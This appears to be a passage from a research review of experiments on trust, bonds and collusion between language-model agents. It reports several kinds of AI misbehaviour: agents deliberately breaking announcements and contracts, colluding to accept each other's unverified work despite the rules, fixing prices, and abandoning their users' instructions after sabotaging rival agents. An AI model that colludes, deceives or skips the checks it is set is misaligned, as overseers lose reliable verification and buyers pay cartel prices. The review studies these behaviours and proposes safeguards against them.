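An agent may not need a signal or a bond if its partner knows exactly which model it runs on, because the partner can predict its conduct by testing that model. A hospital can put a model through the same test hundreds of times and erase its memory after each attempt, which a community can't do with an applicant. If the model ships the goods in all 300 independent test deals, the hospital can be about 95% confident that it would cheat in no more than 1% of similar deals.

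The actual deal has to resemble the tests, however, and small differences may matter. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three leading models play six games in groups over ten rounds. In each round, a model made a private plan, announced what it would do and then acted. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break almost all its announcements in another. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90% of the broken announcements already conflicted with the model's private plan. Some models treated announcements as binding, which put them at a disadvantage from the first round against models that treated them as non-binding. A hospital that knows which model its partner uses, and has tested it in a different kind of deal, may therefore still be badly wrong about what the model will do.

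The partner's principal can also change the agent without changing its name. The principal might add a hidden prompt instructing a normally honest model to accept the syringes and keep the gloves, or might train the model further after the hospital has tested it. Either way, the hospital would be dealing with a different agent from the one it tested.

Trusted hardware, which Dafoe and colleagues list among the tools for making commitments, could help by certifying which weights and prompt are running. A principal may want to keep the prompt private because it may contain the highest price the agent is allowed to pay. Dafoe and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that let someone use information for one narrow purpose while the rest stays secret. Such a check might confirm that a prompt matches an approved template without revealing the price. It would still miss instructions that reach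 the agent later, such as in a message from its principal halfway through the deal.

A hospital that can't check any of this can ask for a bond of at least 2, payable to it if the goods don't arrive. If the agent cheats, the hospital gets 0 from the swap and at least 2 from the bond, no less than if both had shipped, so it no longer needs to know what the prompt contains. But the hospital would now gain by denying that the goods had arrived, so someone else has to verify the delivery.

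## Experiments on cooperation between language-model agents

In theory, repeated play, reputation, mediators and contracts can all sustain full cooperation between self-interested players. Tewolde and colleagues tested how much cooperation language models achieve with each. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasons before answering and one that doesn't. Newer models have since overtaken all six. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points.

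The models played four social dilemmas. The prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as the hospital swap. In a public goods game, three players each chose whether to contribute to a shared pool. In a trust game, one player chose whether to invest with another, who chose whether to share the return. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each named a price from $2 to $5 and both received the lower one. If the prices differed, the player with the lower price also took $2 from the other, so each had an incentive to undercut the other slightly.

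Tewolde and colleagues ran every match-up of models three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Average payoff | Average payoff after selection among models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation (partner's own record) | 0.32 | Not calculated |
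| Reputation (also the records of the partner's past partners) | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. This baseline depends on the set-up. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), groups of identical models decided how many tokens to contribute, and cooperation ranged from 0% for Qwen to 100% for Claude. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that models in a prisoner's dilemma cooperated either far more than people do or not at all. The instruction to maximise points may explain some of the difference. That instruction is close to what a company would tell an agent that buys and sells for it.

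For mediation and contracts, each player proposed a mediator or contract, the players voted, and the winning proposal applied to all of them, so one good proposal was enough. In the public goods game, 94% of proposed contracts would have made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. Mediation did slightly worse than contracts because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. Contracts benefited some models more than others. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56.

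Reputation did worst. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, most models often defected in the first round, before anyone had a record. In later rounds, models defected at least 80% of the time against partners that had just defected, but they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, so agents benefited little from a good record. Shortening the expected length of the game raised cooperation, although a shorter game should make a good reputation less valuable. This suggests that the models were not simply weighing future gains against immediate ones.

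### Why selection raised cooperation

Tewolde and colleagues also calculated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever models performed best. They started with equal shares of each model and, over 1,000 steps, increased the shares of models that earned more than average. The models themselves didn't learn or change.

Without a mechanism, this process lowers average payoffs, because a model that sometimes cooperates earns less than one that always defects and so loses users. Repeated play can reverse this. Suppose some agents in the hospital swap ship until their partner cheats, and others never ship. With a 0.8 chance of another round, two agents that ship until cheated earn 10 each over the whole game, and two that never ship earn 5 each. In a mixed pair, the agent that never ships earns 7 and its partner earns 4.

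If half the agents start by shipping, they average 7 and the others average 6. The cooperative agents then gain users, meet their own kind more often and pull further ahead. But if they initially make up less than a quarter of the population, they earn less than the others and selection eliminates them. The near-perfect score for repeated play therefore depends partly on which models were present at the start.

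Under mediation, selection mainly removed models that used the mechanism badly. GPT-4o averaged 0.24, compared with about 0.86 for Claude and both versions of Gemini. It sometimes recognised that delegating was its best option but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Selection under contracts also reduced the share of occasional defectors. Most of the reasoning the surviving models gave for cooperating was about their own payoff, and none of these results required them to be kind. The calculation doesn't show what would happen if a principal trained an agent specifically to exploit mediators or contracts.

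### Promises, words and code

In these games, contracts were enforced automatically and the players knew exactly what each outcome was worth. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) used a board game called CT-Bench, in which agents also had to work out what to agree on. Two players crossed a board of 16 squares, and each move onto a coloured square used up a chip of that colour. One player started with red chips and the other with blue. Reaching the goal earned 20 points, plus 5 for every chip left over.

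Players could make non-binding promises to pay for some of each other's later moves. Across six models, they failed to pay 32% of the time when a promise came due. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Some of these failures may have been unintentional, because a player could run out of the right chips.

In one version, the players first negotiated a contract listing the squares each would pay for. Another language model turned the contract into code, and the game transferred the chips automatically. The players' joint reward rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. In a second version, the contract was the transcript of the negotiation, and a language model read it at each move to judge whether the contract covered that move.

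The difference was largest on boards where neither player could reach the goal alone. Both players finished 61% of the time without a contract and 79% of the time with a coded one, but only 46% of the time with a contract in ordinary language. Both kinds of contract covered roughly 2.6 squares per game, but the players needed four chips from each other in total, so they had to make further deals. They made 1.4 such deals per game after a coded contract and 0.7 after one in ordinary language. Players with an ordinary-language contract were also more likely, when refusing a deal, to say that the contract already met their needs. A vague agreement can be worse than none if it stops the parties from arranging the rest of what they need.

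On boards where only one player needed help, coded contracts raised that player's average reward by 68% but did not significantly raise the stronger player's. The stronger party in a real market might therefore have little reason to sign.

Agents may also sign contracts and then break them. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), agents acting as customers and suppliers often broke agreements with partners who were keeping them. A preliminary analysis of the agents' reasoning classified 93.6% of customers' breaches as deliberate, compared with 55.6% of suppliers'. Making the terms easier to meet did not stop the breaches. This suggests that contracts scored high in the four dilemmas because they were enforced automatically, and that agreement alone would have achieved much less.

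CT-Bench is also limited because each model played only against a copy of itself. Two copies are likely to interpret a vague promise the same way and make similar plans, whereas the hospitals' agents could run on models from different companies. Most models also played each board only once under each type of contract.

### Whether agents check what a signal is based on

Agents may cooperate more readily with partners they believe are like them. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told models how similar their partner was, on a scale from 0% to 100%, before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

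One argument for responding to such a score considers an agent that plans to cooperate and believes that if it decided to defect instead, its partner would defect too with probability *b*. Defecting would then bring 1 with probability *b* and 3 otherwise, an average of 3 − 2*b*. This is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation if *b* is above one half. The argument is controversial because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's. Evidential decision theory, which treats a choice as evidence about what else will happen, supports the argument, but causal decision theory, which counts only a choice's effects, still recommends defecting.

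Six of the nine models always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, and most of this change had occurred by 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, and less often at higher scores. GPT-4o chose largely at random. Kundu and colleagues collected only ten answers from each model at each score, so small differences mean little.

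The researchers did not base these scores on any measurement. In a second experiment, they told five of the models that the score came from a particular test, such as a science exam, a personality questionnaire or a set of moral dilemmas. The choice of test made little difference. Gemini and Claude even responded to scores supposedly based on dice rolls or coin tosses. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly treated these as noise, but both sometimes cooperated when a random score reached 100%.

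Kundu and colleagues then calculated similarity scores from the models' actual answers to a difficult exam. The answers differed so much that the models almost never cooperated with these scores, and their average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma was 1.02. When the models instead judged their similarity by reading each other's answers and reasoning, they rated themselves as much more alike, and the payoff rose to 1.62. Both sides gained from these generous ratings, but a partner that defected regardless could have exploited them.

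The results may overstate how readily an agent would accept a similarity score in a market. The score appeared in the model's own instructions, which it has some reason to rely on, and it might give the same number less weight if a partner supplied it. But a similarity score is easy to fake. If agents respond to the score without checking its source, they might do the same with a receipt for a burned payment.

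Announcements are a harder test because agents can compare them with the choices that follow. Shi and colleagues ran experiments in which models announced a choice before making it. In one game, five diners split a restaurant bill. Everyone does better if all order a cheap meal, but each diner gains by ordering an expensive one. The table shows the average payoff per round when one agent running on Llama 4 Maverick joined four agents running on another model.

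| The other four agents | Llama's payoff (announcing first) | Llama's payoff (announcing last) | Others' payoff when Llama announced first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 0.23 | 2.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.02 | −0.10 | 2.62 |

When the other agents announced that they would order cheap meals, Llama tended to order one too, but the others then ordered expensive ones. Llama did worse when it announced last, after reading the others' promises. The gap lasted for all ten rounds, even though every agent saw what the others had ordered and rated their trustworthiness after each round.

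When Claude and GPT played together, they learned from the record. In the first round, both announced cheap meals and ordered expensive ones about 90% of the time. By the fourth round, they were truthfully announcing expensive meals, and their trust ratings of each other had risen from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5. They still ordered expensive meals and earned no more than before, so the ratings reflected honesty about the next order rather than willingness to cooperate.

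A broken announcement doesn't always harm anyone. In groups made up only of Llama agents, 98% of announcements were false, but the agents mostly announced expensive meals and ordered cheap ones. They earned 2.99 each, almost the full payoff for cooperating. To judge whether an agent is safe to deal with, a partner therefore needs the agent's record of actions, because a count of its broken promises could be misleading.

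### Gossip as an alternative to payment

Agents can also learn about strangers from others who have dealt with them. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this with a game in which one agent, the donor, can take a loss to give another a larger benefit. No pair meets twice, and agents alternate between the roles of donor and recipient. After each meeting, the recipient can post a public message praising or criticising the donor.

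Suppose a donor gives up 1 point so that the recipient gains 3, and agents refuse to help anyone whom others have reported as selfish. A donor that refuses keeps 1 point now but loses the 3 it would have received on its next turn. Donating is worthwhile if the agent values a point on its next turn at least a third as much as a point now. More generally, the minimum fraction is the amount the donor gives up divided by the amount the recipient gains. As with the other mechanisms, universal refusal is also stable.

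When the game had no fixed end and agents could not gossip, six of the eight models never donated, and the other two donated in 8% and 36% of rounds. With gossip, donation rates ranged from 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100% for the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1. In games with a known last round, where self-interested agents have no reason to donate, the reasoning models mostly refused even with gossip. This suggests that they donated in the open-ended games to protect their reputations. Some models without step-by-step reasoning donated in both kinds of game.

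Gossip worked even though some of it was false. Agents occasionally praised partners that had refused to donate or criticised ones that had donated. Zhu and colleagues also added an agent that never donated and never posted. The others donated to it far less than to one another, and reasoning models criticised it in 92% of their encounters.

These results are much better than those for reputation in the four dilemmas. The agents in the gossip study received a verbal judgement of each donor instead of a list of past moves, which may have made it easier to see the benefit of a good record. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 0 or 1 that had no agreed meaning, cooperation fell sharply in most models. The agents' instructions also described how to find stable strategies in repeated games. Without those descriptions, Llama 4 Maverick and Kimi-K2 cooperated less, but the strongest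 reasoning models still cooperated fully.

An earlier donor-game study by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) is mainly of historical interest. Zhu and colleagues point out that it gave agents central access to records of one another's behavior and used a fixed number of rounds, so mutual cooperation was not a stable outcome for self-interested players.

Gossip costs an honest agent nothing, unlike a burned payment, but it requires witnesses and lasting identities. A single silent outsider is easy to defend against, but a principal running a thousand false identities could have them praise one another and criticise honest rivals. Zhu and colleagues did not test such an attack.

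### Experiments that come close to paying for trust

A limited search found no experiment in which language-model agents could burn money to win a stranger's trust. The closest match is a punishment game in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025), which used GPT-4o to simulate people who watched a player refuse to share $10. Each simulated observer could pay $2 to take $6 from that player. A new partner then learned what the observer had done and decided how much to entrust to them. The experimenters tripled this sum, and the observer decided how much to return.

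Partners entrusted an average of 50% of their money to observers who had punished and 41% to those who hadn't. This trust was justified, since punishers returned 55% of what they received and the others returned 45%. Observers punished 65% of the time when they knew that a partner would find out and 49% of the time in private.

The signal worked only because of two components that Cross and colleagues had added to reproduce a known result with people. First, they gave the agents different personal backgrounds. Without these, every agent punished, so punishing revealed nothing. Second, they prompted partners to consider what kind of person they were dealing with. Without that prompt, partners trusted punishers and non-punishers equally, although punishers still returned more. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4o can respond to a costly signal when prompted to think about it, but not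 that an ordinary purchasing agent would.

Besides using up money, punishment harms someone who behaved selfishly, so observers learn something about the punisher's sense of fairness. Paying to punish also does not necessarily help a group. In the comparison with human behaviour mentioned above, agents bought punishment in a median of 97% of runs, and contributions fell furthest among the models that spent the most on it.

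Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested bonds more directly in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, which simulated an online market where GPT-4o agents bought and sold goods whose quality only the seller knew. A seller made $4 by honestly selling a high-quality item and $6 by passing off a low-quality item as high-quality. In one version, buyers had only ratings to judge sellers by. In the other, sellers could also attach a warrant, an $8 deposit on each high-quality item that the buyer could claim if the item wasn't as described. Making a claim cost the buyer $1.

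A seller that lies about an item with a warrant expects to make 6 − 8*p*, where *p* is the chance that the buyer makes a claim. Honesty is more profitable if *p* is above one quarter. Buyers have good reason to claim, since a claim brings them $7 after its cost.

| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 357 | 462 |
| Sales of misdescribed goods | 45.8 | 14.0 |
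| Sellers' total profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |
| Buyers' total benefit | 776 | 1,485 |

Misdescribed goods fell from about 13% of sales to 3%, and both buyers and sellers were better off. With ratings alone, every seller planned to exploit buyers near the end of the game, when a bad rating would no longer matter. Many also intended to return under a new identity. A deposit discourages exploitation near the end of the game because the seller can lose it even on the last sale.

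Lei and colleagues ran each version of the market only five times, with one model. Warrants also did little when sellers were told that they faced a price war, with misdescribed sales averaging 8.0 with warrants and 9.8 without. The market verified every claim correctly and immediately, which is the hardest part of running a bond between two hospitals. Because the experiment had no burned payment, it can't separate the effect of the money at risk from the effect of buyers seeing that a seller had made some kind of commitment.

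### The missing test

To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare a burned payment, a bond, a free message and no message in the same game. Suppose one agent, the sender, wants ten exchanges with another, the receiver. Half the senders have hidden instructions to ship whenever the receiver does, and the other half have hidden instructions to keep the goods. Both groups are told to otherwise earn as many points as they can. The game expels a sender after its second theft.

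With the payoffs used earlier for entry rites, acceptance is worth 10 to a cooperative sender and 4 to an exploitative one. A receiver gains 2 by accepting a cooperative sender and loses 3 by accepting an exploitative one, so it should refuse if it can't tell them apart.

| Condition | What the sender can do first | Cooperative sender's gain if accepted | Exploitative sender's gain if accepted | When the receiver should accept |
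|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | Nothing | 10 | 4 | Never |
| Free message | Promise to ship | 10 | 4 | Never |
| Burned payment | Give up 5 points for good | 5 | −1 | If the sender paid |
| Bond | Deposit 5 points and lose them at the first theft | 10 | −1 | If the sender deposited |

The payment and the bond are the same size and should separate honest from dishonest senders equally well, but honest senders get their money back only with the bond. If receivers accept many senders in the free-message condition, they are responding to words that both honest and dishonest senders can write.

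A second burned payment, of 3 points, would test whether receivers understand why the cost matters. Both kinds of sender gain by making it, so a receiver should still refuse. Researchers could also impose the 5-point payment on randomly chosen senders and tell the receivers they had done so. In the experiments with people, an imposed payment barely changed how much the payers contributed, so it should not make receivers trust a sender more here. In another version, senders could falsely claim to have paid, and receivers could check a record for free. Counting the receivers who check the record would directly measure whether agents verify a signal.

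The test should pair each model both with itself and with others, without naming the partner's model, so that researchers don't mistake cooperation based on perceived similarity for trust. It should also describe the game as an ordinary trade. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that their models did best in the prisoner's dilemma partly because the game was common in the models' training data. Researchers would also need to check that senders follow their hidden instructions, since an agent told to ship may still cheat.

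An experiment would need about 160 independent pairs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 30% to 45%. The wording and the goods should vary between pairs, because a model may give nearly the same answer each time it gets the same prompt, and those repeats would not count as independent.

The comparison between the two burned payments matters most in practice. If receivers accept senders that have paid 3 points as readily as those that have paid 5, an exploitative agent can pay 3 points to be accepted and still gain 1 point overall, while each receiver that accepts it loses 3.

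## Experiments on collusion between AI agents

A bond can enforce a price-fixing agreement just as it can enforce an honest swap. Suppose two syringe sellers, A and B, face the same payoffs as the hospitals. Charging a high price corresponds to shipping, and cutting the price corresponds to keeping the goods. Each seller deposits 1.5 with a third party and loses the deposit if it cuts its price. The table gives A's profit first and B's second, after subtracting any lost deposit.

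| | B keeps its price high | B cuts its price |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its price high** | 2, 2 | 0, 1.5 |
| **A cuts its price** | 1.5, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 |

Each seller does better by charging a high price whatever the other does, just as each hospital did better by shipping. Together the sellers earn 4 instead of the 2 they would earn by competing. If hospitals buy as many syringes as before, they pay the extra 2. If the higher price makes some hospitals buy fewer, the hospitals lose more than the sellers gain.

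The cartel's bond may even be easier to run. The holder has to find out whether usable gloves arrived to enforce the swap, but may only have to read two prices on a website to enforce the cartel. Cartels also need such a device more. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) points out that courts don't enforce contracts between cartel members, so a cartel needs other punishments. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that moves money when set conditions are met, could provide them. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a literature review, reports the argument that such a contract could automatically record a sale at the wrong price and punish the seller.

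In *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2017) described a case where deposits help first one side and then the other. A client pays two cloud computing companies to do the same calculation and compares their answers. The companies could both skip the work and return the same false answer. Suppose the work costs each of them 10, and the client takes a deposit of 30 from each. If the answers differ, an arbiter determines which company's answer is wrong and gives its deposit to the other company. If one company sends the agreed false answer, the other gains 10 by sending it too, but 30 by secretly doing the work and sending the correct answer. Neither can therefore rely on the other to cheat.

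The companies can make their collusion work again by signing a contract with each other. If each would lose a further deposit of 25 by betraying the other, betrayal brings only 5, and cheating the client becomes stable. Dong and colleagues respond with a third contract, in which the client forgives and rewards one company that reports the collusion. The informer still sends the false answer, so it doesn't lose its deposit with its partner. Dong and colleagues prove that rational companies will then do the work honestly. But the proof needs an arbiter who can establish the right answer, so it doesn't cover collusion over prices, where there is no right answer to check.

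### Agents that stop checking each other's work

Agents can also collude without any bond. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied whether collusion continues after the reason for it is gone. The study used a game from *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026). Two agents each check a short computer program for bugs, exchange a few messages of at most 200 characters, and then decide whether to accept each other's work. The rules let an agent accept only on the basis of its partner's complete work log. The log is at least 2,000 characters long and never fits in the messages, so an agent that follows the rules always rejects.

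However, an agent earns 10 points when its own verdict is right and another 10 when its partner's verdict is right, so accepting usually earns it more points. An episode counts as collusive if both agents accept anyway. Shi, Zhang and Yang found such episodes in 94% of runs across ten models.

Cahyono let pairs of agents play until both had accepted in two episodes, saved their history, and resumed play from that point with one thing changed. He collected 15 histories from each of three models. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

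| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reward continues) | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
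| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward continues, one agent replaced | 33% | 79% | 49% |

Pairs that never received a reward never colluded. Once collusion had started, the agents' memory sustained it. Deleting only part of the memory usually did not stop the collusion, though GPT-6-Luna stopped colluding when it lost its past messages. In a small follow-up with that model, collusion also died out once the rewarded episodes had dropped out of memory.

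The penalty was probably too small to test deterrence well. If both agents' work is sound, mutual acceptance earns each of them 20 points, or 10 after the penalty, while mutual rejection earns them nothing. An agent that began rejecting sound work on its own would avoid the 10-point penalty but lose 10 points for a wrong verdict, so it would gain nothing. Only a penalty above 20 points would have made colluding worse for the pair than rejecting each other's work.

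When there was no reward, replacing one agent stopped mutual acceptance because the newcomer followed the rule. The remaining agent changed less, and still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. If the reward continued, the newcomer also learned to accept unverified work. Even when the newcomer ran on a different model, collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs.

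The most reliable remedy was to make the rule possible to follow. Cahyono lifted the message limit so that complete logs could get through, and made one agent's work faulty. Agents with a history of collusion accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases, and agents with no memory never accepted it.

This behaviour was closer to a shared shortcut than a conspiracy. When an auditor asked GPT-6-Luna agents whether the complete log had arrived, they truthfully said no all 60 times, although the answer lost their partner points. Whether collusion persists after the reward stops may also depend on the task. In a database search task, telling GPT-6-Luna that the reward had stopped cut collusion to 1 episode in 25. Still, a principal who relies on two agents to check each other gets unchecked work whether they are conspiring or taking a shortcut, and would not learn this from the current incentives.

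### Groups of Claude agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a market with three to eight Claude sellers. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the sellers had a private channel, one suggested in the first round that they coordinate who would cover which niche, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without that channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board.

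The agreement on minimum prices is clear evidence of collusion. The price matching is weaker evidence, because competing sellers also end up with equal prices, and Anthropic doesn't report how far the matched prices were above the competitive level.

Anthropic attributes the ease of collusion partly to the agents' similarity. In another experiment, 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave a code branch the same name. Similarity benefits sellers because each only has to choose the price the others choose, but it does harm when agents need to act differently. Agents sharing a system with limited bandwidth flooded it with requests, and in one run it accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply lowered their rewards.

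Agents were also poor at pooling information. In one test, groups of four had to choose between two options, and each member held some facts that the others lacked. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Agents that can fix prices together therefore aren't necessarily good at cooperating in general.

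The clearest case of a commitment between agents came from an experiment in which Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents sabotaged each other's work. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the languages, and the losers accepted the result and gave up on their users' instructions. Anthropic calls this a "self-negotiated commitment device". It ended the fight, but whether it was collusion depends on whether the losing agents' users would have accepted the contest.

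### Prices set by language models

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning programs could keep prices high in a simulated market without communicating. Fish and colleagues later found the same with pairs of GPT-4 agents that had instructions to maximise long-run profit but no instruction to collude. Garra (2026) recounts in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* that slight changes of wording altered the prices considerably. GPT-4 is now long out of date, but newer studies have reused the same kind of market.

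*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) used four sellers and the cheapest models from four companies, with reasoning off or at its minimum. The sellers couldn't communicate. Each unit cost 1 to make, the competitive price was 1.33, and a monopolist would have charged 2.05. A seller that cut its price to 1.50 while the others charged 2.05 would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per period, so each seller had a strong incentive to undercut the others.

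Four Claude sellers nevertheless captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopolist. Four Gemini sellers captured 72%, four DeepSeek sellers 24% and four GPT sellers none, because GPT's prices drifted above even the monopoly level. Mixing the models did not by itself reduce collusion. Gemini opened with the highest price and pulled market prices up, but Claude and DeepSeek earned more than Gemini by pricing a few cents below it.

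The way a company sets up its agent can also affect whether prices stay high. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) compared two designs. Agents that chose a price every period after reading the full history, including the rival's prices, could keep prices high when they played copies of themselves. Agents that worked from a summary and revised their pricing only every 25 periods moved toward the competitive price. The designs differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't identify which difference was responsible.

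High prices alone don't show that sellers would punish a rival for cutting its price. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) tested this by copying a running market, forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price for a single period, and comparing the rival's next move in the two versions. Of nine language models that were prompted but not trained for the task, only GPT-5.2 punished the cut, by matching it in full, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Many of the others seemed to follow fixed rules, since their prices became more or less competitive when the same market was restated in a currency that made the numbers ten times larger. Several wrote about price wars in their notes but never started one.

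Tran and Yu also trained small models against different rivals. A model whose rival copied its last price learned to keep prices high, but ignored price cuts when it later played a copy of itself. A model whose rival often undercut it learned to match the cuts. Both pairs of copies earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit and charged almost the same price, so a competition authority couldn't have told from prices and profits alone which pair had a working cartel. A 10% price cut was profitable against the first model and lost money against the second, although the second result appeared in only four of nine training runs.

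### Whether colluding agents need a costly signal

None of the agents in these pricing and checking experiments had to burn money or post a bond to win one another's trust. The Claude sellers needed at most a few messages, and the agents in Cahyono's game mostly repeated a shortcut that had earned them points. Their situation was easier than the hospital swap because they dealt with each other repeatedly and could see or learn what the other had done. A seller that cut its price risked the other matching the cut in the next round. Similar models may also choose the same high price without considering retaliation.

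Plain messages that cost nothing to send can persuade an agent to collude, even when it has no shared history with the sender. Margolin (2026), in *A Push Down the Mountain*, had Google's Gemma 3 12B play a bank in a simulation based on litigation over the London silver price. Another party asked it to collude. It agreed in 5% of runs when the request was neutral, 25% when the request emphasised losses and 33% when it emphasised blame. When the request used praise, an endorsement from a second bank raised agreement from 18% to 40%. These results come from one small model in an unfinished study.

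Bonds could matter more where habits and messages fail to sustain collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) predicts that differences in patience undermine collusion, because an impatient seller has more to gain by undercutting now and cares less about a later price war. A bond penalizes undercutting immediately, so it could keep such a seller in the agreement.

If nobody punishes price cuts, selection among models could also remove agents that keep prices high out of habit, as it removed unprotected cooperators in Tewolde and colleagues' calculation. Lee already found that followers earned more than the model that raised the price. If such agents were removed, sellers who wanted to keep the price high would need some way to bind one another to it.

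Researchers could test this by adapting the four-condition experiment proposed in the previous section. The sellers would run on different models and meet only a few times, and some would be instructed to undercut the others whenever that was profitable. Depending on the condition, sellers would have no way to signal, or could send a free message, burn a payment or post a bond. If prices stayed high only with the payment or the bond, a lack of credible commitment would be limiting collusion. If a free message kept prices just as high, blocking bonds would do little to protect buyers. Forcing a price cut, as in Tran and Yu's audit, would show whether the sellers were enforcing high prices themselves.

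### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard against a cartel's bond is for the holder to refuse it, as courts refuse to enforce cartel contracts. This is easy if the terms set a minimum price, but harder if two sellers pledge to use a more expensive component, which might make the syringes safer or might just be an excuse to charge more. A smart contract that runs automatically may also have no holder who could refuse. Refusal only stops collusion that needs the bond, and *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) warns that the risk of collusion remains even when agents don't explicitly use commitments.

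Forbidding agents to collude seems to achieve little unless someone enforces the rule. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents chose how much of two products to sell. Severe collusion, in which the sellers largely divided the products between them, occurred in 50% of runs. A written prohibition in the agents' prompts made no reliable difference. Under a public system of warnings, fines and suspensions, the rate fell to 5.6%. Fines started at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 100%. The system imposed them partly for the same market patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion. The drop shows that the agents responded to enforcement, but not how much buyers saved.

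Bonds could also be made visible to the people they affect. A hospital that could see its suppliers' deposits, and what would forfeit them, could complain to an authority or look for another supplier. The two sellers already know their own terms, so disclosing them to customers would give the sellers no new information. Publishing the terms to everyone is riskier, because a third seller could learn what price to match. *Algorithmic collusion* also notes that private blockchains can make it difficult for authorities to identify who belongs to an agreement, so voluntary disclosure would miss the worst cases.

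Rewarding informers gives colluders a reason to report the collusion. In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) required each robot to post a deposit when it joined a team. A robot that reported collusion received a reward, and those it exposed paid a penalty. In simulations and physical tests, the group performed about as well as one in which nobody colluded. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that colluders could demand collateral from one another as proof of loyalty, much as criminal groups make recruits hand over evidence against themselves. They therefore keep informers anonymous, so that the other colluders don't know whose collateral to take. The scheme assumes that the manager is honest and that the robots respond rationally to money, which Tewolde and colleagues' models did not always do.

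Evidence is mixed on whether removing the incentive to collude reduces collusion. Garra tested three measures on DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers. A warning in the prompt lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Deducting expected legal damages from the sellers' profits brought prices close to that level, and adding an active new competitor pushed them lower still. In Cahyono's game, however, stopping the reward did little to reduce collusion.

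The two results are compatible. Damages and a new competitor made high prices less profitable than low ones, so Garra's sellers had a reason to change. When Cahyono's reward stopped, the agents no longer benefited from accepting, but they wouldn't have benefited from rejecting either, and they carried on as before. Anyone who finds agents colluding should therefore make the honest alternative possible and worthwhile, and wipe the agents' whole memory if they keep colluding.

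Market operators can also make collusion harder to learn. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* suggests limiting messages to what the task requires and using one-off interactions in which agents act without seeing each other's current choices, as in a sealed-bid auction. But the experiments with repeated play and gossip showed that repeated dealing and open messages also help honest strangers cooperate. A sensible compromise for the hospitals might be to collect suppliers' prices as sealed bids but still let the agents discuss deliveries and post bonds on them.

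## What deployed agent markets and networks show

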